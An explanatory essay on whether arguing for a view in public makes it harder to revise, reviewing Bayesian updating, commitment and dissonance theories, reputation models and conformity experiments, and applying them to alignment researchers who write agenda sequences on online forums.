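# Public commitment and belief revision: does arguing for a view in public make it harder to change, and what does that mean for alignment researchers?

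## What it means to commit to a belief in public

Public commitment means stating a position in a way that others can see and trace to the speaker. A scientist who defends a theory at a conference commits publicly, and so does a columnist who predicts an election result under a byline. Since the mid-twentieth century, social psychologists have asked whether people who commit publicly to a position revise it less readily than people who keep it to themselves. The usual answer is yes, but the supporting experiments vary a good deal in strength, and several measured something narrower than a change of belief.

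The question matters in practice for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Many alignment researchers work out their ideas in posts on public internet forums. Often they are arguing for a research agenda, a connected set of problems, assumptions and methods that they propose to pursue over years. Some build their case over a series of posts. The worry is premature lock-in, in which a researcher settles on an agenda before anyone has tested its main ideas and then changes their mind too little in response to later evidence. Nobody has tested experimentally whether this happens to alignment researchers. The evidence comes from laboratory studies of other people doing other tasks, so each inference from those studies to forum posts needs its own argument.

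Belief revision here means changing how confident one is in a claim after new evidence or argument. A private commitment fixes a position for oneself, such as in a notebook nobody else will read. Experimenters like to compare private and public commitments to see whether an audience makes a position harder to change. If people held to a notebook entry as firmly as to a published article, the audience could not be the reason. Consistency pressure is any force that pushes a person to keep an earlier position for a reason other than the evidence. A researcher who repeats last year's view because no new evidence or argument has challenged it is not under this pressure. Isenberg and Brauer (2022), in *Commitment and Consistency*, trace the pressure to the wish to match one's self-image and the wish to match the image one wants others to have.

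### A benchmark for revising too little

To say that somebody revised too little, one needs a standard for how much would have been enough. Bayesian epistemology supplies the usual one. It treats belief as a matter of degree, a "credence" between 0 and 1. Its rule for changing credences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, is to drop every possibility that the new evidence rules out and to scale up the rest until they again sum to 1. With two rival hypotheses the rule comes down to a multiplication, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives in terms of odds:

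posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

If a researcher gives an agenda a 70% chance of success, the odds are 7 to 3. An experiment then produces a result that is four times as likely if the agenda fails as if it succeeds. The odds fall to 7 to 12, or about a 37% chance of success, so the researcher should now expect failure. A researcher who reports 60% has moved in the right direction, but has treated the result as only about 1.56 times as likely under failure. Such shortfalls compound over a long project. Three independent results as strong as the first should take the researcher from 70% to below 4%, but someone who treated each as only 1.56 times as likely under failure would still be at 38%.

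The 60% could still be reasonable. The rule assumes that the researcher has learned only the new result, but they may have received other evidence for the view at the same time. Or they may know of a bug in the experiment that brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. The reasons for the original 70% don't justify the 60%, because the prior already includes them. An advocate can easily count those reasons twice by repeating the old case in response to each new objection and feeling that the objection has been answered.

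The benchmark also applies only to how a belief changes. Many Bayesians allow any internally coherent starting point, so a colleague who began at 20% and a researcher who began at 70% can both revise correctly and still disagree afterwards. Strong confidence in an agenda therefore doesn't show that a researcher is locked into it.

People with nothing to defend also depart from Bayes' rule. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 participants a card drawn from one of two decks with known mixes of suits, and asked how likely it was that the card came from each deck. Almost everyone adjusted their estimates in the right direction. On average, they adjusted too little for strong evidence and too much for weak evidence, treating the very weakest as if it were twice as strong as it was. The same pattern appeared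 among 500 basketball fans who judged a team's chances during a game, and in prices on betting and financial markets.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in an earlier version of the paper, put the crossover from moving too much to moving too little at a signal that is right 64% of the time. Evidence four times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other corresponds to 80%, well into the range where people move too little. On the curve that fits the card experiment, an average participant would treat that evidence as roughly three times as likely, and a researcher who did the same would land at about 43% instead of 37%. Cards are a rough guide to how scientists read experiments, but the calculation suggests that part of any failure to reach 37% would occur without a public statement. People normally move too far on weak evidence, so a committed person who holds back a little could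 arrive at the Bayesian answer by accident. A convincing test of commitment therefore has to compare how far the same evidence moves people who have taken a position and people who have not.

### Standing firm against what?

If the researcher keeps defending the agenda after the bad result, they may be resisting evidence, meaning that their confidence has moved less than it should. But if the critics have offered only disapproval, the researcher is resisting social pressure, which is often a virtue. The two are hard to separate fully in practice because the disagreement of well-informed colleagues is some evidence, even when they give no reasons. That evidence is stronger when each colleague has examined the result than when they are repeating one another.

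A researcher's belief may also change while their public statements stay the same. Someone may privately put the probability of a claim at 37% but keep writing as if it were 70%, to avoid embarrassment or protect a grant. This mainly harms readers and funders, who keep relying on confidence the researcher no longer has. The researcher knows their own view has changed and can quietly start on something else, whereas one who has failed to take in the evidence has no reason to do so.

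From outside, these all look like the same person defending the same view. An experimenter can partly distinguish them by asking for an anonymous rating as well as a public one, and by controlling whether the challenge contains any information. Many studies did only one of these or neither. When participants who announced an answer stick to it in front of a group, the finding may be sound but still leave open how they would respond to a good counterargument, or what they would say anonymously.

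### What makes a commitment bind

People say a great many things in public and feel held to few of them. The best-known account of the difference comes from the social psychologist Charles Kiesler, whose experiments Kiesler (1971), in *The psychology of commitment*, brought together. Kiesler defined commitment as the binding of a person to acts. On this view what gets tied down first is something the person has done, and the belief that goes with the act becomes harder to shift as a result. The binding grows with five features of the act:

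- Explicitness: how plain and visible the act is. A signed statement leaves less room for reinterpretation than a nod.
- Importance: how much the act matters to the person who performs it.
- Irrevocability: how hard it is to undo.
- Number of acts: several acts in the same direction bind more than one, though perhaps not in simple proportion.
- Free choice: how far the person acted without pressure or reward.

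The last item makes the account testable, because it implies that paying people to act on their convictions will make them less committed to those convictions. In *A Test of a Model for Commitment*, Kiesler and Sakumura (1966) paid participants different amounts to perform an act that agreed with what they already believed, and later gave all of them a strong message for the other side. As predicted, the better-paid participants resisted the message less. A large payment gives a person a reason for the act other than conviction, so the act commits them less to the belief.

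The result supports one of the five features. The experiment varied how much people were paid, so it provides no direct evidence about the effect of audiences. The message also had no known evidential weight, unlike a card drawn from a known deck, so the difference between the groups doesn't show whether the poorly paid held on to their views too stubbornly or the well paid gave them up too easily.

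Later summaries keep most of Kiesler's list. According to Isenberg and Brauer, commitments have more effect when they are public, active, voluntary, and hard to take back. They attribute the advantage of public commitments to greater accountability. But most of the studies they survey measure compliance with a request, such as whether people donate, vote, or save energy after an earlier pledge or small agreement. The purpose of a pledge to give to charity is to follow through, whereas nobody gains when a forecaster sticks to a forecast that has gone wrong. A method that reliably gets people to keep promises might have little effect on their credences, so the compliance studies offer only suggestive evidence about belief.

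### How alignment researchers argue in public

Much of this argument takes place on two websites run by the same team. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum for people who want to reason better, and it has long carried a lot of writing about AI. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a more selective site for alignment researchers. Its posts automatically appear on LessWrong too, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, and Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts to their own site.

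*How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a set of questions and answers published by the AI Alignment Forum in 2021, says that unfinished ideas are welcome, including any thought that a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab. But only some 50 to 100 members could post without review, although several hundred researchers had by then contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. The forum's organisers preferred it to journals and conferences because it offered immediate publication and distributed quality ratings, which they likened to peer review. They also hoped that the site would become "the archive and library of the field", so early thoughts posted there go into what is meant to be a permanent record.

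Authors can group posts into a "sequence", an ordered set that builds towards a larger point than one post could make. The AI Alignment Forum launched with three sequences on major approaches to alignment, published in daily instalments planned to run for six to eight weeks. They included *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and *Value Learning*, which Rohin Shah wrote and compiled. Three years later the organisers were recommending both to newcomers as introductions to the field. Other researchers, including Alex Turner, have since written long series of their own.

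Readers respond with comments and votes. Votes add up to a score, called karma, for each post and author, and on LessWrong the votes of high-karma users count for more. The site asks people to vote for what they want to see more of, which is different from voting on whether a post is correct. In 2022 it began letting readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. Dates and scores remain visible. In the LessWrong (2025) archive for 31 December 2025, a post called "The Plan − 2025 Update" has 96 points and 21 comments. An episode of LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), a podcast of narrated posts, features another researcher's review of the year, which divides that researcher's work into eight "thrusts" and ends with a plan for 2026.

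Such a sequence looks like a strong commitment by the criteria on Kiesler's list. It is explicit, since the argument is in writing under a name. Some of the names are pseudonyms, but a pseudonym with years of posts and karma gives its owner a reputation to protect. The subject is also very important to the people involved. The forum's organisers wrote that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. And authors mostly choose their own topics. Where an employer pays for work on the agenda, Kiesler and Sakumura's result would suggest that the sequence commits the author to their beliefs less, if anything, though a salary that depends on the agenda also gives the author a separate motive to defend it.

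How many acts of commitment a series of ten posts involves depends on how it was written. If the author finished the whole text before publishing the first post, they decided only once to argue the case. An author who writes each post after reading the replies to the previous one decides each time whether to continue, which is closer to the repeated acts Kiesler had in mind. That author also has ten chances to hear why the idea is wrong.

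Irrevocability is the weakest match, because an author can edit a post or publish a correction, although the replies and quotations remain. LessWrong members also revisit old work in an Annual Review, in which they nominate posts that are one to two years old, spend about a month writing critiques of them, and then vote on which proved most valuable. Some authors have used the review to rewrite or reassess their own posts. Researchers also move beyond published work that others still recommend. One commenter on the Alignment Forum's list of introductions complained that it was out of date, partly because Paul Christiano's work had by then gone far beyond *Iterated Amplification*, the sequence of his that the list recommended.

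The match with Kiesler's features yields the hypothesis that researchers who have argued for an agenda in a public series will revise their views less, on the same evidence, than researchers who were equally confident in it but kept their reasoning private. Comparing people who post with people who do not would be a poor test, because those who write ten posts in favour of an idea were probably more convinced to begin with and have probably thought about it for longer. Some of their apparent resistance to changing their minds would then be due to greater initial confidence, and some might be due to knowledge that their critics lack.

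## Four explanations of the pressure to stay consistent

If researchers who argue in public revise their views less than equally confident colleagues who keep their reasoning to themselves, something other than the evidence must be holding them back. Psychologists have proposed three main explanations for effects like this, and economists have added a fourth. The explanations differ on whether the pressure changes what people believe or only what they say, and the remedy depends on which it is. Asking for views anonymously should help someone who is worried about looking foolish, but it would do little for someone who has convinced themselves.

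### Cognitive dissonance

The social psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957 and presented it to *Scientific American* readers in *Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1962). In the theory, "cognitions" include anything people know or believe about the world, themselves, and their past behaviour. Two cognitions are dissonant if one, taken alone, would lead you to expect the opposite of the other. People normally say what they believe, so "I believe X" is dissonant with "I told the seminar that X is false". Dissonance is uncomfortable, so people try to reduce it.

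How much dissonance a statement produces depends on the reasons for having made it:

dissonance = D / (D + C)

D is the total weight of the cognitions that conflict with the statement, and C is the total weight of those that fit with it, including any pressure or payment. Suppose a speaker's contrary belief has weight 2, and their only reason for speaking was a small fee with weight 1. The ratio is 2/3. With a large fee of weight 4, the ratio would be 1/3. The theory therefore predicts that people who argue against their own view for a small fee will shift further toward the position they argued for than people who are paid a large one. Psychologists have mostly tested this by induced compliance, in which they lead participants to argue against their own view and then measure their attitude.

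An alignment researcher who argues sincerely for an agenda, by contrast, has nothing to reconcile at first. The dissonance begins with a bad result, such as when the researcher has written ten posts in favour of the agenda and its central experiment fails. The researcher could resolve the conflict by publishing a retraction, but also by finding fault with the experiment, deciding that it was never central, or collecting more arguments for the agenda. Festinger expected people to change whichever cognition resists change least. The ten posts are on record and readers have quoted them, so the researcher's opinion of the experiment may be easiest to change. On this account, publicity matters because it makes the past act harder to deny or forget, and the researcher really does fail to take in the evidence.

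In the induced-compliance experiments, dissonance is supposed to change a belief. Here it would keep people from changing a belief they had argued for in public, so the experiments are at most indirect evidence for this explanation.

Elliot Aronson, who had studied under Festinger, later argued that the most important conflict is with people's view of themselves. In this self-justification version of the theory, "I am a sensible person" conflicts with "I spent three years promoting a mistake", so people defend the earlier choice to keep seeing themselves as sensible. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, complained that such revisions had replaced a need for something like logical consistency with a need to preserve self-esteem, and no longer covered some of Festinger's important examples and data. They suggested that the result might be a different theory,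 one older than Festinger's.

In Festinger's original version, a bad result puts any sincere advocate under pressure. In Aronson's, the pressure depends on what the advocate takes pride in. A researcher who takes pride in having spotted the right approach early would be under strong pressure to defend it, but one who takes pride in changing their mind promptly might find stubbornness more embarrassing than error. Given LessWrong's purpose, some of its authors probably do take pride in changing their minds, though this could also make them slow to notice when they are being stubborn.

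### Self-perception

Daryl Bem argued in 1967, and more fully in 1972, that the same findings could be explained without discomfort. In Bem's view, people often learn their own attitudes as they learn other people's, by looking at what the person did and under what circumstances. Someone asked whether they like brown bread may reply that they suppose so, since they are always eating it. An onlooker who hears a person praise a dull task for a small fee will guess that the person rather likes it, but will not draw that conclusion if the fee was large. If speakers interpret their own behaviour in the same way, the poorly paid ones will report liking the task more, as dissonance theory also predicts.

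According to Bem, people infer their attitudes from their behaviour only to the extent that their inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (quoted in Greenwald, 1975). Researchers' inner cues about many of their ideas are like this in the first months. A researcher who has written four posts about a vague hunch might infer from the posts that they consider it promising.

The damage would then come before any bad result. Suppose the researcher's real reasons support 50% confidence in the agenda, but the four posts have raised it to 70%. A result four times as likely if the agenda fails as if it succeeds should lower their confidence from 50% to 20%. Starting from 70%, they end up at 37%, even though they apply Bayes' rule correctly to the result. Dissonance instead gives the researcher a motive to treat the result as weaker evidence than it is. Someone who measured only the researcher's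 final confidence could not tell whether it had been too high before the result or the researcher had discounted the result. Measuring confidence both before and after the result would help. Self-perception should also matter less as a project goes on and the researcher gains better grounds for an opinion than their own posts.

Psychologists looked for an experiment that would decide between dissonance theory and self-perception theory. Snyder and Ebbesen (1972) reasoned that reminding people of their initial attitude should increase attitude change if dissonance is at work, because it makes them more aware of the conflict, and reduce it if self-perception is at work, because it strengthens the inner cue. Greenwald argued that the theories could not be made to give clearly contradictory predictions. For example, a reminder might also make the old attitude harder to abandon. People would then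 look for another way to reduce dissonance, and their attitude would change less under dissonance theory too.

### Impression management

James Tedeschi, Barry Schlenker and Thomas Bonoma proposed in 1971 that psychologists had mistaken pretended changes of mind for real ones. People learn from childhood that others distrust those who contradict themselves, so they try to appear consistent whether or not inconsistency bothers them privately. A participant who has praised a dull task to a stranger for very little money looks like a liar to the experimenter. The participant can look honest again by saying afterwards that the task was quite enjoyable. Participants who were paid a lot have an obvious excuse for their praise, so they don't need to pretend.

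This explanation predicts the same pattern of answers as dissonance and self-perception, but participants may still think exactly what they thought before. It also requires an audience that knows about the earlier statement and will see the later one. A participant who believes that nobody can connect the two has no reason to try to appear consistent.

If authors are managing impressions, their behavior will depend on what their readers admire. A researcher whose funders want steady progress would try to seem steady. A researcher whose most important readers praise people for admitting mistakes could make a show of changing their mind, perhaps by more than the evidence supports. Impression management explains resistance to revision only where audiences take consistency as a sign of honesty or competence.

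### Reputation signalling

Economists asked why an audience would think better of someone for being consistent. *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) starts from the idea that behaving consistently signals personal and intellectual strength. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) had already shown how wanting to look like a fast learner can make people reluctant to revise their decisions. In its model, a manager invests in a project over several periods while learning how profitable it is. Some managers have more accurate private information than others. Each knows how accurate their own is, but the market has to infer this from what they invest.

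At first, the manager has no record to defend. Managers with accurate information have more reason to depart from what everyone expects than those with poor information, so a bold first investment makes a manager look able, and managers exaggerate. Later, the market compares each investment with the manager's previous one. A large correction suggests that the early information was bad, so managers correct too little. If researchers who publish agendas behave the same way, they will be overconfident in their first posts and too slow to retreat in later ones.

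*Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols* (Li, 2005) uses a simpler model that makes the incentive easy to calculate. An expert reports twice on whether a project is good, the second time with better information, and afterwards everyone learns the truth. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 200 researchers judge whether an agenda will work, and half of them are able and half less able. An able researcher's early view is right 80% of the time, and their later view is always right. A less able researcher's early view is right 50% of the time, and their later view is right 60% of the time. If everyone reports honestly, the outcomes are as follows.

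| Early view, later view | Able researchers | Less able researchers | Share who are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Wrong, right | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Right, wrong | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 20 | 0% |

Before the truth comes out, 62% of the researchers who kept their view are able (80 of 130), compared with 29% of those who changed it (20 of 70). So readers who think less of someone for changing their mind are inferring correctly.

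A less able researcher may endorse the agenda and then receive evidence against it that they know has a 60% chance of being right. If they announce a change of mind, readers will put their chance of being able at 40% if the new evidence is right and at zero if it is wrong, which averages 24%. If they repeat the endorsement, there is a 40% chance that it was correct, in which case readers will put their chance of being able at 73%. Otherwise readers will put it at zero, so the average is 29%. The researcher therefore does better by repeating a claim that they think is probably false.

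If every less able researcher stood firm, readers would infer that anyone who changed their mind was able, and changing one's mind would become attractive again. Li shows that less able experts instead settle on repeating their early view some of the time. With the numbers above, they do so in about 23% of the cases where their early and later views conflict, while able researchers always report the change.

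The distortion can be much larger. In one of Li's examples, only one expert in a thousand is able. The other 999 have an early view that is right half the time and a later view that is right 90% of the time. The able expert's early view is right 95% of the time, and the later view is always right. Ordinary experts whose two views conflict repeat the early one about half the time, hoping people will take them for the rare expert who knew from the start.

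In these examples, people stay honest largely because they fear being found wrong. Alignment researchers may wait many years to learn whether an agenda works, and some will never find out. If readers in the case of the 200 researchers could judge only by consistency, anyone who repeated their first view would score 62% and anyone who changed it would score 29%, at least until the readers adjusted. Even the able researchers would then gain by ignoring their better evidence.

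Li also found conditions under which a change of mind is a good sign. Able experts must learn faster than others, and a top reputation must be worth disproportionately more than a good one, as it might be when the decisions concern wars or financial crises. Less able experts then stick to their first view so often, hoping it proves right, that those who change their minds are abler on average. They do this even though changing their minds would look better, because the reward for having been right throughout is so large. Readers who respect people for changing their minds may therefore get fewer honest revisions than they hope for if they most admire those who never had to.

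An expert who reports only once, after seeing all the evidence, has no earlier statement to protect and gives their latest view. But nobody hears the early view, which also contained some information. Asking for both views at the end does not recover that information in the cases Li analyses, where able experts learn faster. The expert gives the latest view twice, like a researcher who claims to have held that view all along.

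### What each explanation predicts

Some of the predictions below follow directly from the theories, but others, especially those about the audience's size and expertise, need extra assumptions.

| | Cognitive dissonance | Self-perception | Impression management | Reputation signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the effect survive an anonymous final rating? | Yes | Yes | No, unless people imagine an audience | No |
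| Does private belief change, or only the public statement? | Belief | Belief, mainly where it was weak or vague | Possibly only the statement | Only the statement |
| Does free choice matter? | Yes: pressure or pay helps to justify the statement | Yes: a forced statement reveals little about one's attitude | Yes: audiences excuse what people had to say | Yes: a forced statement reveals little about ability |
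| Does a larger or more expert audience strengthen it? | Somewhat, by making the statement harder to deny | Little | Yes, if the speaker cares what the audience thinks | Yes, if the audience controls rewards, but experts may also catch errors sooner |
| Does it weaken if the audience rewards revision? | Little, unless the speaker adopts the audience's standard | Little | Yes, and it may reverse | Yes, if the reward outweighs the apparent loss of ability |

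For dissonance, "belief" in the second row includes a belief that fails to move when it should. All four explanations give free choice a role, so finding that it matters does little to show which is right. Anonymity is a more useful test, provided the experimenter makes clear what is anonymous. Someone who signs an article and later fills in an anonymous questionnaire still knows that they signed the article, so dissonance and self-perception should both affect their answers. If the article was anonymous too, it is easier to disown and dissonance should be weaker, but self-perception, Bem's explanation, should have almost the same effect because the author can still observe what they wrote.

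Several of these processes can operate in the same person. A researcher might first defend a result to appear consistent, then come to believe the defence because they have written it out so many times.

### Good reasons for staying put

Authors may also be right to hold their position. They have often spent months on a question that a critic has considered for an afternoon, and they may have run small unpublished experiments. They may also have already considered the objection when they formed their view, in which case hearing it from somebody else should hardly change their minds.

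This possibility complicates the anonymity test. An author with better information and an author who has rationalised the evidence away will each give the same answer on a secret ballot as in a public post. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to give committed and uncommitted people the same information at the start, which is easy in a laboratory but nearly impossible on a forum.

Consistency also has practical value for other people. Students choose projects and colleagues plan experiments on the assumption that an agenda will still exist next year. The business school IESE's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) similarly argues that sticking with a past business decision can create stability, although the sunk-cost effect has long been a standard example of irrationality. People show this effect when they continue with a failing venture partly because of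 what they have already spent on it.

Stability of this sort is a reason to keep working on an agenda, but not evidence that the agenda will succeed. After the bad result, a researcher could reasonably tell their collaborators that they now give the agenda a 37% chance of success, that the alternatives look worse, and that they will carry on for another year. They would be keeping their promise even though they had revised their belief. An observer who saw only that the work continued might wrongly conclude that the researcher had ignored the evidence.

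### The audience in one's head

Even with equal information and a secret ballot, the psychological theories are hard to tell apart. Psychologists call dissonance and self-perception "intrapsychic" explanations because they refer only to what happens in a person's mind, unlike explanations that refer to other people, such as impression management. Tetlock and Manstead (1985), in *Impression management versus intrapsychic explanations in social psychology*, questioned whether experiments could distinguish the two kinds. Someone who has spent years answering critics may rehearse their replies when alone. If that person holds to a position on an anonymous form, a defender of impression management can say that they were performing for an imagined audience. Some theorists have also counted people's efforts to control the impression they make on themselves as impression management, which is very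 close to Aronson's self-justification.

The flexibility works in the other direction too. If a public setting makes people more consistent than a private one, impression management explains this easily, but a dissonance theorist can reply that speaking in public makes the act more important and harder to take back, which produces more dissonance. The finding would therefore be compatible with both theories.

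*Distinguishing Intrapsychic From Interpersonal Motives in Psychological Theory and Research*, a later review, treats the two sets of motives as distinct and finds that researchers have sometimes undermined their theories by confusing them. This is compatible with Tetlock and Manstead's doubts, because two distinct motives can still produce the same answers on a questionnaire. An explanation that allows for imagined audiences can be tested only if it specifies who the audience is and when the person thinks of it. For example, a researcher who imagines a sceptical mentor should behave differently from one who imagines loyal followers. An experimenter could test this by prompting participants to think of one or the other before asking for an anonymous rating.

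If the effect disappears when the final rating is anonymous, that is good evidence that concern for appearances caused it. If the effect remains, the participants may have changed their beliefs, or they may still be concerned about how someone who isn't present would judge them.

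## Judgment experiments: stating an answer before hearing the other side

The most direct laboratory test of commitment is to have people write down an answer, let them learn that others disagree, and count how often they switch. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, ran the classic version with 101 psychology students at New York University. They borrowed the task from the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose participants said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task is easy, and people who did it alone averaged well under one error each. In Asch's main experiment, though, each participant heard several other people, all working for Asch, agree on an answer that was plainly wrong.

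### Pads, paper and signatures

Deutsch and Gerard gave each student two series of 18 judgments. The lines stayed in view during one series, and in the other the experimenter removed them before anyone answered. On 12 judgments in each series, three other people all gave the same wrong answer, so each student had 24 chances to go along with an error. In the face-to-face setting, these people were accomplices sitting in the room. In the anonymous setting, students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, while an assistant controlled lights on a panel that seemed to show what three other students had chosen.

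Some students gave their answers without writing anything first. Others wrote down their own judgment before they learned what the group thought. One set wrote on unsigned sheets, which the experimenter had promised not to collect, and later threw them away. Another set signed their sheets and knew that the experimenter would collect them at the end of each series. A third set, in the anonymous setting only, used a Magic Writing Pad, a toy on which the writing disappears when the user lifts the plastic cover. These students erased each judgment after pressing the button, and the experimenters took care to convince them that nobody else would ever know what they had written.

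The table gives the average number of errors in the group's direction, with the share of the 24 opportunities in brackets.

| What the student wrote first | Anonymous | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 (24.7%) | 7.08 (29.5%) |
| Judgment on an erasable pad | 3.90 (16.3%) | Not tested |
| Judgment on unsigned paper | 1.37 (5.7%) | 1.67 (7.0%) |
| Judgment on signed paper, handed in | 1.38 (5.8%) | 2.52 (10.5%) |

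Writing their answers on paper cut students' errors by between 64% and 77%, but signing the sheet, which made the answers public, did not reduce errors further. Students in the anonymous setting held out equally well with signed and unsigned sheets, and among students who were face to face, those who had signed gave in slightly more often. Deutsch and Gerard had expected signing to make students hold out more, because it added pressure from another person to their own wish to be true to themselves.

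Deutsch and Gerard's support for the prediction comes from the students who used the pad, who made about 2.5 more errors than students who handed in signed paper. They suggested that unsigned paper had worked so well because students did not quite believe it was private, since ink stays on the page where somebody might see it. They called this a "hunch" and did not report measuring what the students believed about the sheets.

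If the hunch is right, the pad shows the effect of a private commitment and the sheets show the effect of a public one. Students made 2.0 fewer errors with the pad and 4.5 fewer with the signed sheet, so private commitment would account for a little under half of the signed sheet's effect. But unlike the pad, the sheets kept all of a student's earlier judgments in view, so anyone who repeatedly gave in could see a growing list of answers they had abandoned. That might be embarrassing even with nobody else looking.

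The evidence for a purely private effect is also the weakest. Each of these groups had only 11 to 13 students. The difference between students who wrote on the pad and those who wrote nothing barely reached the usual 5% threshold, even with a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. It would not have been significant in a two-tailed test, and it was not significant in either series alone. Writing on paper had a much larger effect that passed far stricter thresholds, so the small group sizes are less of a worry there.

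The "public" condition was also not very public. The signed sheets went to one experimenter, and the people who disagreed with the student never saw them. In the anonymous condition, many students did not realise that the others could not identify their answers, according to questionnaires they filled in afterwards. The experiment therefore compared having one reader with having possibly none, and provides little evidence about the effect of a large audience of colleagues.

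### A note to oneself

Writing may also have helped the students by aiding their memory, apart from any pressure to be consistent. Deutsch and Gerard noted that the pad stopped people from misremembering their first impression after they had heard the others. Once the lines were gone, a judgment written before anyone else had spoken was probably the best evidence the student had, so relying on it was sensible.

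The results from the two series fit this idea. Without writing, students conformed more when judging from memory than when the lines were in front of them. They averaged 3.15 errors from memory and 2.77 with the lines in view in the anonymous setting, and 4.08 and 3.00 face to face. Among those who wrote on paper, this difference mostly shrank or vanished, and anonymous students with signed sheets averaged only 0.46 errors from memory. Yet of the 90 students who filled in a questionnaire, 51 said they had been more certain with the lines in view, and only 2 said the opposite.

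So once people had written down an answer, being less sure no longer made them give way more often. This helped them here, because they had written their answers after seeing the lines clearly. But an early post about a research agenda is often a guess. If rereading it has the same effect, the author could end up defending that guess as firmly as an observation.

Students who did the memory series first also made more errors over the two series, an average of 5.71 compared with 4.12 for those who started with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard thought that yielding to the group when they were unsure made students readier to yield again when they could see the lines and had less excuse. The wish to be consistent could apparently keep people agreeing with the group, as well as sticking to their own answers.

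The pressure to conform was strongest when the group had a shared stake in the result. Another 15 students, also in the anonymous setting, heard that their group of four was competing with 19 other groups and that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. They averaged 12.47 errors, more than half of the possible total, and seven of them mentioned feeling an obligation to the others in their group. None of these students had written down their answers first, so it is unclear whether doing so would have helped them resist loyalty to a team. Many alignment researchers who post about an agenda work on it with colleagues, so this condition may be more relevant to them.

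### Standing firm when the group is lying

Commitment made the students more accurate because the experimenters had arranged for the group to be wrong. Deutsch and Gerard thought groups could use social pressure to protect independent thinking, by expecting members to form and express their own judgments before agreeing on anything. This is good advice when people's first impressions are reliable and the danger is that everyone copies the first speaker. On a forum, readers would write down their view of a post before reading the comments.

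It is less clear whether the students were reasonable to stand firm. Suppose that everyone picks the right line 95% of the time, and that mistakes fall equally on the two wrong lines. A student sees line B as the match, and three others each report line A. If all four judged independently and reported honestly, Bayes' rule gives odds of 1,444 to 1 in favour of A over B. A student who insists on B is correct only because the others are lying, which the student has no way of knowing.

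The calculation depends on its assumptions: if the second and third speakers were only repeating the first, the odds fall to even. A student who suspects that the others misunderstood the task also has good reason to discount their answers. Still, accuracy in this experiment is a poor guide to whether people gave their evidence the right weight.

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two ways a group can sway someone. "Normative" influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, while "informational" influence means taking their answers as evidence about the facts. They designed the anonymous setting to remove most normative influence. Students there still made far more errors than people judging alone, so Deutsch and Gerard inferred that they were treating the group's answers as evidence. Yet writing their own answers on paper first eliminated most of those errors too. The experimenters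 had set out to show that commitment protects people against social pressure, but their reasoning implies that it also made students less responsive to what looked like information. There is some doubt about this because the anonymity was imperfect, so part of the remaining influence may have been ordinary embarrassment.

### Peas in a bowl

In a 2011 working paper, the economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann describe an experiment in which most participants would have done better to change their answer. They showed 54 people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, a bowl of 3,000 peas and asked how many it held. An estimate within 5% of the true number earned €10, and every 5 percentage points of error cost 50 cents. About half of the participants wrote down an estimate, and the experimenter came round to record it. The rest looked at the bowl for about as long without writing anything.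 Everyone was then unexpectedly told that an earlier group's average estimate had been 2,615, and gave a final answer.

Anyone who copied the earlier group's average would have earned €9. Of the 28 people who had made a first estimate, 23 had been no closer to the truth than that average. Yet only about 28% of these 28 people finished within 300 peas of the average, compared with 54% of those who had written nothing. On average, their final estimates were 512 peas further from the truth than those of the people who had written nothing, an additional error of 17 percentage points that costs roughly €1.50 on the pay scale.

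If writing had no effect, a difference in accuracy this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. That is decent evidence from a small sample, and it shows a drawback that Deutsch and Gerard's experiment could not. Holding on to an early answer protects people from a misleading group but also keeps them from learning from a well-informed one.

It is less clear why the writers stuck to their estimates. They might have tried harder than the others and so had better reason to trust their own numbers. Falk and Zimmermann reply that extra effort should have made the writers' final answers more accurate, but they were less accurate. This reply doesn't rule out that the writers overrated their guesses simply because the guesses were precise, without any wish to look or feel consistent. They had a definite number to compare with the new figure, while some of the others may have had only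 a vague impression of the bowl.

In 2011 the economists emphasised reputation, arguing that dissonance could not easily explain the result because both groups had presumably formed an opinion about the peas. But Festinger's theory of dissonance covers what people have done as well as what they think, and only one group had written its opinion down. Everyone in that group had also shown it to the experimenter, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of writing an opinion down from the effect of having someone see it.

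Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, again found that people who wrote down an initial estimate before receiving more information ended up substantially less accurate. This time they investigated the cause and concluded that an internal desire to act consistently explained their findings well. If so, researchers would feel the pressure even if they kept their estimates in a private notebook. The erasable pad result also suggests this, though the effect was weaker than with paper and the evidence for it is thin.

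A first statement can affect later behavior even if it is inaccurate or made without much thought. In another experiment in the 2011 paper, half of 64 participants answered a survey question about how much of a hypothetical €15 they would give to charity. Their average answer was €4.27. Later, all participants received €15 and could donate some of it. Those who had answered the question gave €5.38 on average, while the others gave €7.63. The survey group had underestimated how much they would otherwise have given, and nearly two-thirds of them gave exactly the sum they had named.

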